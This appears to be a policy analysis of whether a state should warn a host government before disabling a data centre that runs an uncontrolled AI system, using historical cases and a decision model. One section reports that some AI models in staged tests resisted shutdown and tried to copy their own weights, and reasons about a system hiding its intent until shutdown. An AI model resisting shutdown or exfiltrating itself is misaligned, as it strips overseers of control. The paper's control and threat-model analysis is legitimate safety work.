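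An AI system may be quicker or slower to move than Careem was. Its weights can cross the network in minutes, and it may have few connections to other companies' software. But a model with 1 terabyte of weights needs something like eight to sixteen high-end AI chips to run one copy, and serving many users takes far more. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes the head of an AWS partner firm on how scarce computing capacity for AI has become. An operator with idle chips at a second site might restart the system within an hour or so, while one without them might have nowhere to run it for weeks, even if the weights are safe on a disk.

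On 24 March Amazon confirmed that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region again, according to CRN's *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East*. Amazon said many affected customers were by then running their applications from other parts of the world.

A week later, on 31 March, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) made an explicit public threat against 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi AI firm G42. It set a deadline of 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April and said it would hit one of their facilities for every further assassination in Iran. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) reports that the IRGC also urged employees to leave their workplaces and residents within a kilometre to evacuate. They had about a day to do so. Amazon was not on the list, although an Iranian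 news agency had included AWS in an earlier list of "legitimate targets", according to RUSI.

The first reported strike after the threat may have come before the deadline. Gizmodo's *Amazon Facilities in Bahrain Hit Again as Iran Follows Through on Threat* cites a Financial Times report, based on one person familiar with the matter, that an Iranian strike damaged Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain on 1 April. Early that morning, Bahrain's interior ministry had said that crews were fighting a fire at an unnamed company's facility after an Iranian attack. Amazon declined to comment.

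On 2 April the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain and hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai's government media office called the Oracle report false, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). The Bahrain claim has some outside support from Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), the incident log of a software company that ran a service there. The log attributes the outage to the loss of several zones, and its entry for 2 April gave no timeline for restoring service. This is evidence of serious damage, but it doesn't show when the damage happened or whether the centre was destroyed.

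Repairing the sites took far longer than moving work off them. Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that on 30 April AWS expected repairs in the UAE to take several more months and advised customers to move whatever they could still reach and restore the rest from remote backups. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July the IRGC claimed another attack on Amazon's Bahrain site, with cruise missiles. Haranas reports that in mid-September AWS gave up on data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain because it could not restore it, though most customers had re-established themselves elsewhere from backups or from data that was still accessible.

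Much of the migration followed the first strikes and AWS's advice, weeks before the threat of 31 March, so many customers had already moved by April. That makes it hard to measure the effect of a warning by treating March as the case without one and April as the case with one. Nobody has published a count of what moved between the threat and the next strike. The threat also didn't name Amazon, and people who relied on its deadline might have been hit before it passed. Iran's aims were different from A's, too. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to impose costs on the Gulf states and on American companies. If so, customers leaving didn't defeat its aim, whereas A would fail if the AI system escaped.

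The months after the strikes are more informative. A surprise attack destroyed data that existed in one place and only interrupted services that had copies elsewhere. Since a model can be very expensive to train, its operator has a strong reason to keep a second copy elsewhere, and A should find out whether one exists before it gives up the benefits of a warning to keep its plan secret. Damage can also make it harder to move whatever survives. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a database company's incident report, records that customers could neither move their workloads from Bahrain to other regions nor back them up. If A damages a site only partly, the hospital may therefore find it harder to leave than it would have before the attack.

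Cloud workloads also move for ordinary commercial reasons. RUSI notes that the big providers don't reveal where they host each client's workloads, and that these can shift between regions more or less seamlessly. So A's knowledge of which building the system runs in can go out of date while A is still deciding whether to warn anyone.

### Hardening the site: Fordow in 2025

How quickly H or the operator could harden the site depends on the method they expect. If A plans to issue a remote command with stolen passwords, the operator can change them within minutes. To prepare for a network disconnection, it could activate a spare line or set up a satellite link, which might take hours or days. Backup supplies make a power cut hard to arrange. AWS says its data centres have redundant power, water and internet connections, and a warned operator might only need to fill its generators' fuel tanks.

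Physical protection is usually slower. Chan notes that the fences, guards and cameras at data centres are meant to keep out intruders, not missiles. The cooling units and generators often stand in the open, and Kahn quotes an analyst who says losing some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. A former US official told the Guardian that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence. H could perhaps move an existing air-defence battery to the site within days. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres, but no plausible warning would leave enough time to build one.

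In June 2025 satellites photographed Iran hardening Fordow, a uranium-enrichment plant inside a mountain, just before the United States attacked it. Israel had begun bombing Iran on 13 June, and Iran could see that an attack on the plant was likely without knowing the date. On 19 June images from the satellite company Maxar showed 16 cargo trucks on the access road. A day later most of them had moved about a kilometre away, and bulldozers and more trucks stood near the main entrance. The United States joined the bombing on the night of 21–22 June, when B-2 bombers dropped 12 of the heaviest American bunker-busting bombs on the plant.

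TWZ's *Iran’s Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* (2025) argues that Iran was closing the tunnels rather than emptying the plant, as many people had concluded. Most of the vehicles were dump trucks, which are poorly suited to carrying delicate nuclear equipment, and pictures taken after the bombing show the entrances packed with earth. Similar vehicles appeared at Isfahan, another nuclear site, on 20 June. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, agreed that Iran had sealed Fordow but thought that if it could do so in daylight, it could have moved material as well. Brumfiel and Hurt (2025), in *Satellites show damage to Iran’s nuclear program*, quote David Albright, a nuclear analyst who assumed that trucks had hauled any enriched uranium away and noted that the containers were small enough to fit in cars.

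Later reports suggest that Iran had moved the uranium earlier. According to The National (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, tracked a convoy that removed what it thought was a substantial amount from Fordow shortly before the war. The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear chief* (2026) describes a satellite picture of a truck taking 18 containers, which probably held highly enriched uranium, into a tunnel at Isfahan on 9 June, four days before the first Israeli attack. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, thinks that a large share of Iran's stock was at Isfahan when the war began and has stayed there, though his inspectors haven't been able to check.

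If that is right, Iran moved its most valuable material before the bombing started and used the last days for earthworks. A host that has quarrelled with A about an AI system for weeks may likewise copy the weights early as a precaution, and an official warning would then reveal mainly the date and the method. But if A has never raised the system with H, the warning also reveals that A knows about it, and perhaps how A found out.

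Hardening a target can also lead to a more harmful attack. The earth in Fordow's tunnels protected the plant against a raid by soldiers, which Israel had reportedly considered, but did little against bombs designed to penetrate a mountain. TWZ raises the possibility that closing off a ground raid helped push the United States towards bombing, though it has no direct evidence. In the invented case, if H guards the network cables so well that A can no longer cut them, A may consider attacking the power station instead, which also supplies people who have nothing to do with the AI system.

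A's problem is harder than the comparison with uranium suggests. The IAEA had estimated Iran's stock of 60%-enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, and any material moved from one site had to be at another. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so A could inspect the disks afterwards, find the whole file and still not know whether a copy existed. Satellites would not have detected someone carrying that copy out on a drive hidden in a coat.

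### Trickbot: when the first action warns the rest

A can also give a warning unintentionally by acting against one part of a system before the others. This happened in 2020 to the people who tried to shut down Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. Its operators controlled it through servers in many countries.

The security company Intel 471 (2020) detected the first attack on Trickbot on 22 September. Someone, probably the US military's Cyber Command, had broken into the control servers and used them to send infected computers altered settings that cut them off from their controllers. US officials did not expect this to destroy Trickbot and described it as a way to distract the operators for a while, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Krebs on Security (2020). Microsoft announced a separate operation on 12 October, almost three weeks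 after the first attack.

Microsoft and its partners identified 69 core Trickbot servers and disabled 62 of them. The other seven were infected household or office devices that the operators were using as servers. The operators then "scrambled to replace" what they had lost, and Microsoft identified 59 new servers, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft and partners cut off key Trickbot botnet infrastructure* (2020). Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that by 18 October the partners had eliminated 94% of the old and new servers together, which leaves about eight of 128.

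Trickbot's operators used the time between disruptions to make their network harder to disrupt. Intel 471's *That was quick* describes one update in which they added 15 server addresses and kept an address on Tor, an anonymity network that hides a server's location. The Record quotes an analyst who had seen bigger changes in two days than in the previous two years, including less reliance on a type of router that others could easily break into. By November the operators were still carrying out ransomware attacks, but with a different program, BazarLoader.

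It is hard to tell how much the September action hindered Microsoft. The operators had weeks to prepare for another attempt, yet most of the servers on Microsoft's first list were still there for it to disable. Microsoft also coped with the replacement servers because it could find them and had partners around the world who would act on what it found. A might do the same if the AI system moved to a company in a friendly country that could shut it down the same afternoon. A would have much more trouble with a copy in a state that refused to cooperate, or with one that nobody had switched on yet.

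If the AI system runs in two data centres and A disables only the first, the staff at the second have until A acts there to respond, whether or not A has warned their government. Thirteen minutes is enough to send the weights elsewhere over a 10-gigabit link. A therefore has to disable both sites, or cut both sites' outward links, at the same time. If it has warned only one host state, it should assume that the other will soon know.

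### Estimates for the invented case

The next table combines the transfer calculation with evidence from the Gulf, Fordow and Trickbot cases. Lead times are the time left after the delay. The copying figures are exact if the link is otherwise idle, but those for moving and hardening are rough judgements from a handful of cases, none of which involved an uncontrolled AI system.

| Usable lead time | Weights copied at 10 gigabits per second | Weights copied under a 100-megabit cap | Moving the workload | Hardening the site |
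|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 375 gigabytes, over a third of the file | 4 gigabytes | Only if a standby system already runs elsewhere | Change passwords and block remote access |
| 1 hour | The whole file, four times over | 45 gigabytes, under 5% | Restart at a second site that has idle AI chips | Test the generators, post guards |
| 1 day | The whole file | The whole file, with under two hours to spare | A well-prepared company can move, as Careem did | Add a network connection, begin earthworks |
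| 1 week | The whole file | The whole file | Most customers can move if the law lets them | Finish earthworks, perhaps bring in air defences |

A five-minute warning may give an engineer plenty of time to lock A out but be almost useless to a hospital. A day's warning gives a prepared hospital enough time to switch over, but it also leaves enough time to get the weights out under every assumption in the table. Considering only these losses, a warning is therefore easiest to justify at a site with a strict cap and a lead time of an hour or two, provided that someone A trusts can stop people from carrying drives out of the building.

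The estimate also depends on whether H wants to save the system. If H's government is as worried as A is, its engineers can use the hour to isolate the machines, and A loses nothing by warning them. The table shows only what someone who wanted to keep the system running could do.

### What the AI system itself might do

The estimates so far assume that people do the copying. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, occasionally despite instructions to allow the shutdown, and some have tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another machine. The situations were staged, so the tests don't establish how often a system would do the same in ordinary use.

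A system that could read the warning could act on it without telephone calls or meetings, so A should assume it would respond immediately. Five minutes' notice would let it finish a copy it had begun over the open link nine minutes before the warning, when it noticed unusual staff activity.

There is a good argument that the warning would make little difference. A system that aims to copy itself and is able to has no reason to wait for A's message, because it could have used any earlier 13 minutes. On this view, an uncontrolled system's weights have either been copied out already or can't be, so A should worry about the people who receive the warning rather than the system.

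The argument fails if the system has been holding back. It may have avoided a large transfer because someone would notice, but it has little reason to avoid notice once it knows that it will be shut down anyway. Or it may have had no reason to copy itself until a shutdown threatened to stop it from finishing its task. Before the warning, A can't easily distinguish either kind of system from one that would never try to copy itself, because all three look the same.

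People may also unintentionally help an AI system that can't copy itself out alone. When AWS told its customers to move out of the Gulf, they had to send large amounts of data through whatever connections still worked. Staff who heard that their data centre was about to be disabled might lift the cap on outbound traffic so that customers such as a hospital could save their records. While the cap was off, the AI system could use the faster link too. A state that warns the host should therefore ask it to keep the cap on the AI machines while everyone else moves their data out.

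## What silence costs

A warning gives people in H time to save the AI system, but acting without one has four costs of its own. H may take the operation for an attack and hit back. Nobody asks H's engineers for help, although they could cut the cable or search the disks. The hospital and the bank can't switch to backup systems first. And nobody who knows the building gets a chance to tell A that its alarm is false. (Silence towards a friendly host can also damage an alliance, as American officials argued in 2016 before a cyber operation against Islamic State.)

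A message that arrives as the action starts can still reduce the risk of misreading. The other three problems are harder to avoid without earlier warning, because engineers have to reach the machines, the hospital has to move its work, and someone has to check A's evidence before A acts on it.

### A missile without an explanation

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. According to War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, Pakistan's military located the missile near the Indian town of Sirsa at 7:13 p.m. It flew south-west, turned towards the border and crashed near the city of Mian Channu after travelling more than 100 kilometres through Pakistani airspace. The flight took less than seven minutes. The missile was apparently unarmed and hurt nobody, though it damaged some homes.

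After an Indian missile entered Pakistan, India reportedly didn't use the hotline between the two armies. Pakistan's military told the press about the missile on 10 March, after hearing nothing from India. India explained the launch on 11 March, two days after it happened. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) quotes the Indian defence ministry, which blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable". Under a 1991 agreement, each country must promptly investigate any accidental airspace violation and inform the other's air force of the results "without delay".

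Pakistan complained about India's silence as well as the missile. Dawn reported that Pakistan's Foreign Office published a list of questions on 12 March, including why India had not informed Pakistan immediately and had waited until Pakistan made the incident public. The Foreign Office warned that, because distances and response times were so short, a misinterpretation by either side could lead to countermeasures in self-defence with "grave consequences". *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022), published by Pakistan's Press Information Department, records that the government also summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad, rejected India's "simplistic explanations" and demanded a joint investigation.

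Pakistan may have come close to firing back. Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed people who said Pakistan had prepared to launch a similar missile but held back because a first assessment suggested something was amiss. Christopher Clary, the political scientist who wrote the War on the Rocks article, mentions other press accounts in which Pakistan considered retaliating until it found no meaningful damage at the crash site. Neither government has confirmed these accounts. Pakistan's military publicly called the missile "certainly unarmed" and did not attribute any intent to India, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024).

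The timing also helped. A ceasefire between the two countries was holding, and each was busy with another border. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) argues that the same accident could have been catastrophic during the 2019 crisis, when the Indian and Pakistani air forces were attacking each other over Kashmir.

India couldn't have warned Pakistan beforehand because nobody had planned the launch, so the case is evidence only about silence during and after an event. A's position would be worse than India's in at least two ways. First, Pakistan could see from the wreckage that the missile had carried no live warhead, whereas a disabled data centre is real damage and looks the same from the outside whether the attacker wanted to stop an AI system or to blind H before an invasion. Second, A's silence would be deliberate. Clary suggests a fairly innocent reason for India's delay, that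 it may not have known the missile had crossed the border, but A would know what it had done and where.

A late explanation also has to overcome the suspicion the delay caused. Moeed Yusuf, Pakistan's national security adviser, wanted an investigation into whether the launch had been "something more intentional", and said it was hard to believe anything the Indian government said. India was claiming only a maintenance accident. A would have to convince H of something harder to believe, that it had attacked a commercial building to stop a computer program.

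### Whom the host would blame

When the data centre fails, H's cabinet will want to know who did it. RAND, an American research organisation, has put players in a similar position. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor led them towards a recommendation for the president.

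In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals are unknown, are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take control of factories.

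The four groups had 50 players in total. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including seven former or serving principals, the most senior rank in the exercise. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group was made up of officials only, and the third had one official among its twelve players.

In every run the players tried to work out who was behind the attack, because they wanted to respond quite differently to each suspect. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid cooperation in locking down networks. The players regarded these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China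 while asking it for close cooperation. They also leaned towards more aggressive action because they did not know whether more attacks were coming.

If H's cabinet blames A's armed forces and assumes that more strikes will follow, it may mobilise against a government that has already finished its operation. If it instead thinks the AI system has locked out its own operator, it may shut down other data centres needlessly. A could tell H what happened in one telephone call, although H might not believe it.

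The exercise also suggests that a warned host might do what A wants. The players looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. H could do that without first deciding whether A was telling the truth about the cause. Players in all four runs also wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI, set up before any crisis, so they apparently expected to need a rival's help.

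A tabletop exercise can show which questions people get stuck on and what information they lack. RAND uses games for problems whose important factors are still poorly understood. Since all four groups tried to establish who was responsible, real officials very probably would too. But four short games can't show how likely a government is to retaliate. The players bore no consequences for their advice and discussed courses of action that RAND had prepared. RAND's analysts also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and they themselves picked out the main issues from the notes.

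RAND also didn't vary whether groups received a warning, so the results don't measure how much a warning calms a host. The players represented the victim of an AI attack, not a government whose data centre a foreign state had just disabled. They received a confirmed answer in the second turn, but H might wait much longer for one.

### Help that nobody asked for: No-IP in 2014

In 2014, Microsoft disabled part of another company's service, No-IP, without warning the company first. No-IP lets people reach a computer by a fixed internet name even when its numeric address changes. Most customers used it for harmless things such as home cameras and small websites, but criminals used it so that PCs infected with two malicious programs, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, could keep finding the servers that controlled them. Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote that Microsoft had detected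 the two programs more than 7.4 million times in the previous year.

On 19 June 2014 Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for an order against No-IP without notifying the company (an *ex parte* request). A week later the court gave Microsoft control of 23 No-IP domains, the shared endings of its customers' internet names. No-IP told Krebs on Security (2014) that Microsoft first raised its concerns at 7 a.m. on 30 June, when the chief executive was served with the order at his family home.

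Microsoft planned to block more than 18,400 names that it had linked to the malware and let the remaining traffic through. But its servers couldn't handle the volume, so legitimate names stopped working too. According to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014), the outage affected nearly 5 million names and 1.8 million customers. The names on Microsoft's list were less than 0.4% of the affected names. Microsoft blamed a "technical error" and returned the domains on 2 and 3 July. Lemos's *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (2014) reports that the last users were back online after nearly a week.

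None of these customers had a chance to prepare. A No-IP press release (2014) quotes a man who lost the security cameras his family used to watch over his ageing father. With a day's notice, he could have asked a neighbour to look in. A hospital has more to arrange. Even banks with professional IT departments lost services after Iran's strikes on the Gulf data centres. RAND's players wanted backup systems for health care, food and finance in place before an AI emergency.

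No-IP insists that it would have helped. It wrote that "a quick email or call" to its abuse team would have removed the criminals' names, and its marketing manager told Krebs on Security that the team responds to such requests within 24 hours. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, also called No-IP "very responsive" to researchers and police. But Microsoft had told the court that No-IP consistently failed to prevent abuse, despite numerous reports from security firms.

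Microsoft later conceded much of No-IP's case. In a settlement announced on 9 July, it accepted that No-IP had not knowingly been involved, and that No-IP "took immediate corrective action" after reviewing the evidence. Both companies approved this wording, so it isn't independent evidence, but Microsoft would have had little reason to agree to it if No-IP had gone on protecting the criminals.

Microsoft justified its secrecy by arguing that the people running the networks of infected computers would switch to another provider and disappear if the defendants received notice. US prosecutors made a similar argument in 2017 against Peter Levashov, the Russian who ran the criminal network Kelihos. In the order in the Justice Department's *U.S. v. Levashov* (2017), the court accepted that he would move his servers, change his malware's code or find another way to blunt the operation if he received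 notice.

But Levashov was the suspected criminal, whereas No-IP was a company whose service criminals had abused. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, accepted that there might be a good reason to hide the case from the botnet operators, but saw none for hiding it from No-IP. It called the idea that No-IP would have tipped off the operators "utter nonsense".

State A should likewise ask who in H would want to save the AI system. Perhaps nobody in the government would, and only a few people at the operator. Even a willing helper, though, has to act fast enough. No-IP's 24 hours may be a good response time for an abuse department, but the weights in the invented case could be gone sooner than that, even under the cap. If A warns anyone, it needs to reach someone who can disconnect the machines during the call.

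### The host as a check on false alarms

Because No-IP didn't know about the case, it couldn't correct Microsoft's evidence either. On the morning of the seizure, No-IP found that only a little more than 2,000 of the 18,400 listed names were still active. If that count is right, almost nine-tenths of the list was out of date. No-IP says its normal abuse procedures had already removed many of the inactive names.

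Microsoft had also told the court that it would let traffic through to No-IP's other names, "if there are any such sub-domains at all". No-IP could have resolved that doubt by showing the judge its customer numbers. EFF argues that No-IP could also have prevented the technical failure. No-IP's servers normally answered billions of queries a day, and its own staff knew that traffic best.

State A's alarm could be false for ordinary reasons. The suspicious traffic might come from a security test, as it did in the 2026 break-ins. The operator might have shut the system down the day before or moved it to another site. State A might have found the right company but the wrong building. H's engineers could check who rents the machines, read the logs and see what is running, while A would have to infer all this from abroad. A mistake would needlessly disrupt a hospital and could make A legally the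 wrongdoer.

A denial from H is weak evidence on its own. A government that wants to keep the system will deny that anything is wrong, and an honest operator may not know that something is. OpenAI's staff, for example, might sincerely have denied the Hugging Face intrusion in the first days after it became public.

A could instead ask H to do something A can observe, such as disconnecting the suspect machines for ten minutes while A watches the activity that alarmed it. If the activity continues unchanged, A either has identified the wrong machines or is dealing with more than one copy. If it stops, H has seen evidence of its own and can leave the machines disconnected. The hospital's machines can stay connected throughout. But the request would reveal to H's engineers, and anyone they talk to, which machines A suspects. A pause in the activity also isn't conclusive, since a system that knew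 about the test could stop on purpose.

### The case for silence

A warning prevents these harms only if H uses it well. Suppose H's government knows about the AI system and wants to keep it, perhaps because its army has come to depend on it. H will then understand the operation even without a warning, and will object to it. It won't send engineers to help, and it will call the alarm false even if the alarm is true. It may also retaliate for the loss whatever A told it beforehand. By warning such a host, A could lose the weights and gain little except time for the hospital to prepare, if H passes the message on.

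This argument is strongest if H's retaliation doesn't depend on what H believes about A's aims. Usually it will depend on that, at least in part. India and Pakistan are hostile neighbours that have fought three wars, but Pakistan still seems to have held back once it suspected a mistake. Even a hostile H might respond less violently if it thinks it has lost one building than if it thinks a war is starting. But H needs to know A's aims when the building fails, not the day before. The risk that H will misread the action is therefore a better argument for telephoning during it than for warning a hostile host in advance.

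A warning can also start the confrontation that A hopes to avoid. If A tells H that it will disable the site at noon unless H does so first, A gives H useful information about a danger but also makes a threat with a deadline. H's leaders may refuse because they don't want to be seen giving in, even if they would gladly have switched the system off on their own initiative. The legal demand that precedes a countermeasure is also partly a threat.

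President Kennedy's advisers debated whether to give a warning before using force in October 1962, after American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recorded in a memorandum of 18 October that everyone favoured a political step, such as a letter of warning to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, before a blockade or an invasion. They disagreed about an air strike. Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, both former ambassadors to Moscow, wanted to warn Khrushchev first. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and General Maxwell Taylor did not, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, was undecided.

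Two days later, a planning paper on the air strike, now in the State Department's published records, recommended giving Khrushchev no advance notice. Its main reason was that "there is no notice to which he cannot make a politically damaging reply". He might, for instance, have offered talks or appealed to the United Nations, and Kennedy would then have had to bomb Cuba anyway or abandon the plan. The planners had tried and failed to draft a convincing warning. They proposed a statement that would reach Khrushchev at about the time the strike began.

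John McCone, the director of the CIA, suggested an open ultimatum giving the Soviets and Cubans 24 hours to begin dismantling the missiles or face attack. McNamara opposed threatening an air attack as too risky, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026). He preferred a blockade followed by negotiations, in which he expected the United States would have to make concessions, such as removing its missiles from Turkey and Italy. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on television two days before it took effect.

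Announcing the blockade of Cuba beforehand didn't weaken it, because Kennedy wanted ships to turn back. A warning could have ruined an air strike by giving the Soviets time to hide the missiles or prepare to use them. Disabling AI infrastructure is more like the air strike if someone can copy the model weights elsewhere within minutes. It is more like the blockade if the host state can stop the copying first, because the host can then comply without the acting state losing anything.

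A may also have an advantage that Kennedy lacked. The Soviet Union had put its missiles in Cuba on purpose, whereas H may neither know about the AI system nor want it. In that case, A can give H the address and the evidence and ask it to cut the cable, without mentioning a deadline or what A might do itself. This is a request for help, and a friendly government may well treat it as one, though a rival with A's warships off its coast may not. If H refuses, A has lost surprise and could act only against an explicit objection. A should therefore decide before it calls whether it would accept a refusal. If it would go ahead anyway, H has good reason to treat even a polite call as an ultimatum.

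## Weighing warning against silence

A small decision model can help state A compare what it would lose by warning H with what it would lose by staying silent. The illustrative model below uses guessed probabilities to compare two options: disabling the site without notice, or warning H first and acting alone if H doesn't help.

### The model

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
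| s | Chance that an unannounced action stops the AI system | 0.7 |
| c | Chance that a warned host cooperates | 0.6, then 0.3 |
| h | Chance of success if the host cooperates | 0.9 |
| e | Chance that the warning defeats the action if the host does not cooperate | 0.5 |
| m0 | Chance of retaliation without a warning | 0.2 |
| m1 | Chance of retaliation with a warning | 0.05 |
| L | Loss if the AI system survives | – |
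| R | Loss from retaliation | – |

The expected loss of each option is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If A gives no warning, the system survives with probability 1 − s and H retaliates with probability m0, so the expected loss is (1 − s)L + m0R.

If A warns H, A can succeed in two ways. With probability ch, H cooperates and the joint effort works. With probability (1 − c)s(1 − e), H doesn't cooperate, but the warning doesn't defeat A's own action and that action works. The expected loss is then [1 − ch − (1 − c)s(1 − e)]L + m1R.

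A should warn if that is the smaller loss, which means if

(m0 − m1)R + [ch + (1 − c)s(1 − e) − s]L > 0.

The first term is the retaliation that a warning avoids. The term in square brackets is the change in A's chance of stopping the system, which is negative when the warning reduces that chance more than H's help increases it.

Suppose c is 0.6. A's chance of success is then 0.54 + 0.14 = 0.68 with a warning and 0.70 without one. The warning lowers the chance of success by two percentage points and the chance of retaliation by 15, so A should warn if 0.15R is more than 0.02L. This is true if retaliation (R) would be more than about 0.13 times as bad as the system's survival (L).

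If c is only 0.3, the chance of success with a warning drops to 0.515. A should then warn only if R exceeds about 1.2L, so retaliation would have to be worse than the outcome A is trying to prevent.

If A ignores retaliation, the break-even value of c is se ÷ [h − s(1 − e)], or 0.35 ÷ 0.55, which is about 0.64. A should then warn a host only if it thinks the host is nearly twice as likely to help as not.

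### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the case with c at 0.6 and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Low value | A should warn if | High value | A should warn if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, success without warning | 0.5 | Always | 0.9 | R exceeds 1.2L |
| c, cooperation | 0.3 | R exceeds 1.2L | 0.9 | Always |
| h, success with the host's help | 0.7 | R exceeds 0.93L | 1.0 | Always |
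| e, warning defeats the action | 0.1 | Always | 0.9 | R exceeds 0.88L |
| m0 − m1, retaliation avoided | 0.05 | R exceeds 0.4L | 0.3 | R exceeds 0.07L |

A's own chance of success, s, has the largest effect per point. Raising s by ten points moves the bracket eight points against warning. The same increase in h or c moves it about six points in favour, and the same increase in e moves it about three points against. If the host is unhelpful (c at 0.3), e matters more than h, because A will probably have to act alone after warning.

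The difference between m0 and m1 is the hardest input to estimate, and it may be smaller for a hostile host. If A could calm H just as well by telephoning during the action, only the bracket could justify an advance warning, and c would have to be above 0.64.

### What lead time changes

A longer lead time raises c, because H's officials have more time to find someone with the authority to act. It also raises e, because it gives an operator who wants to save the system longer to do so. It can even lower h, because if the site's outward link has no cap, someone at the operator could send the weights abroad while well-meaning officials are still working out which cable to disconnect.

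The values of c, h and e below are again guesses, loosely based on the transfer times worked out earlier. The other inputs stay the same.

| Lead time and link | c | h | e | Success with a warning | A should warn if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, either link | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 53% | R exceeds 1.1L |
| 1 hour, capped | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 70% | R exceeds 0.03L |
| 1 hour, open | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 34% | R exceeds 2.4L |
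| 1 day, capped | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 65% | R exceeds 0.3L |
| 1 day, open | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 43% | R exceeds 1.8L |

A one-hour warning is the best choice at the capped site and the worst at the open one. The cap matters more than the lead time, so having the limit lowered first by someone A trusts is probably more useful than arguing about whether to give H one hour or three.

### Doubt about the threat

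So far the model assumes that the danger is real. Let q be the chance that it is, meaning that the AI system really is out of control and really is in that building. If the alarm is false, A has nothing to gain by stopping the system, but H may still retaliate for the attack. The condition becomes

(m0 − m1)R + q[ch + (1 − c)s(1 − e) − s]L > 0.

If the bracket is positive, A should warn whatever q is. If it is negative, a lower q weakens the only argument for silence without changing the risk of retaliation. So as long as a warning makes retaliation less likely, doubt can change A's decision from silence to warning, but never the reverse.

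A may well have more reason for doubt than its analysts admit. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 probability estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending four defence colleges, and most of the questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

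Suppose that c is 0.3 and that A considers retaliation as bad as the survival of the system, so R = L. If q is 0.9, A should warn only if R exceeds 1.1L, so it should stay silent. If q is 0.57, the threshold falls to 0.7L and A should warn.

The officials also tended to believe whatever the question suggested. Friedman asked half of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, for example, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average probabilities for such opposing statements added up to 110% instead of 100%. An analyst asked "Is there a rogue system in this building?" may similarly lean towards yes. Friedman's remedy is to estimate several explanations side by side, which for A would include a security test, a wrong address and an ordinary criminal.

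A warned host can also check whether the alarm is false. Let K be the damage from disabling an innocent site, including the harm to the hospital and the bank. If a cooperative host always discovers a false alarm, a warning prevents (1 − q)cK of damage on average, where 1 − q is the chance that the alarm is false and c is the chance that the host cooperates. With q at 0.57 and c at 0.6, that is about a quarter of K.

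The value of asking depends on how much the answer could change A's mind. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) discusses this using the search for Osama bin Laden. In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anything from 30 or 40% to 95%. Obama found the range confusing and settled on about 50/50. The paper shows that someone who has to choose now should average the estimates, giving more weight to the more credible ones. Weighting estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95% equally gives 69%.

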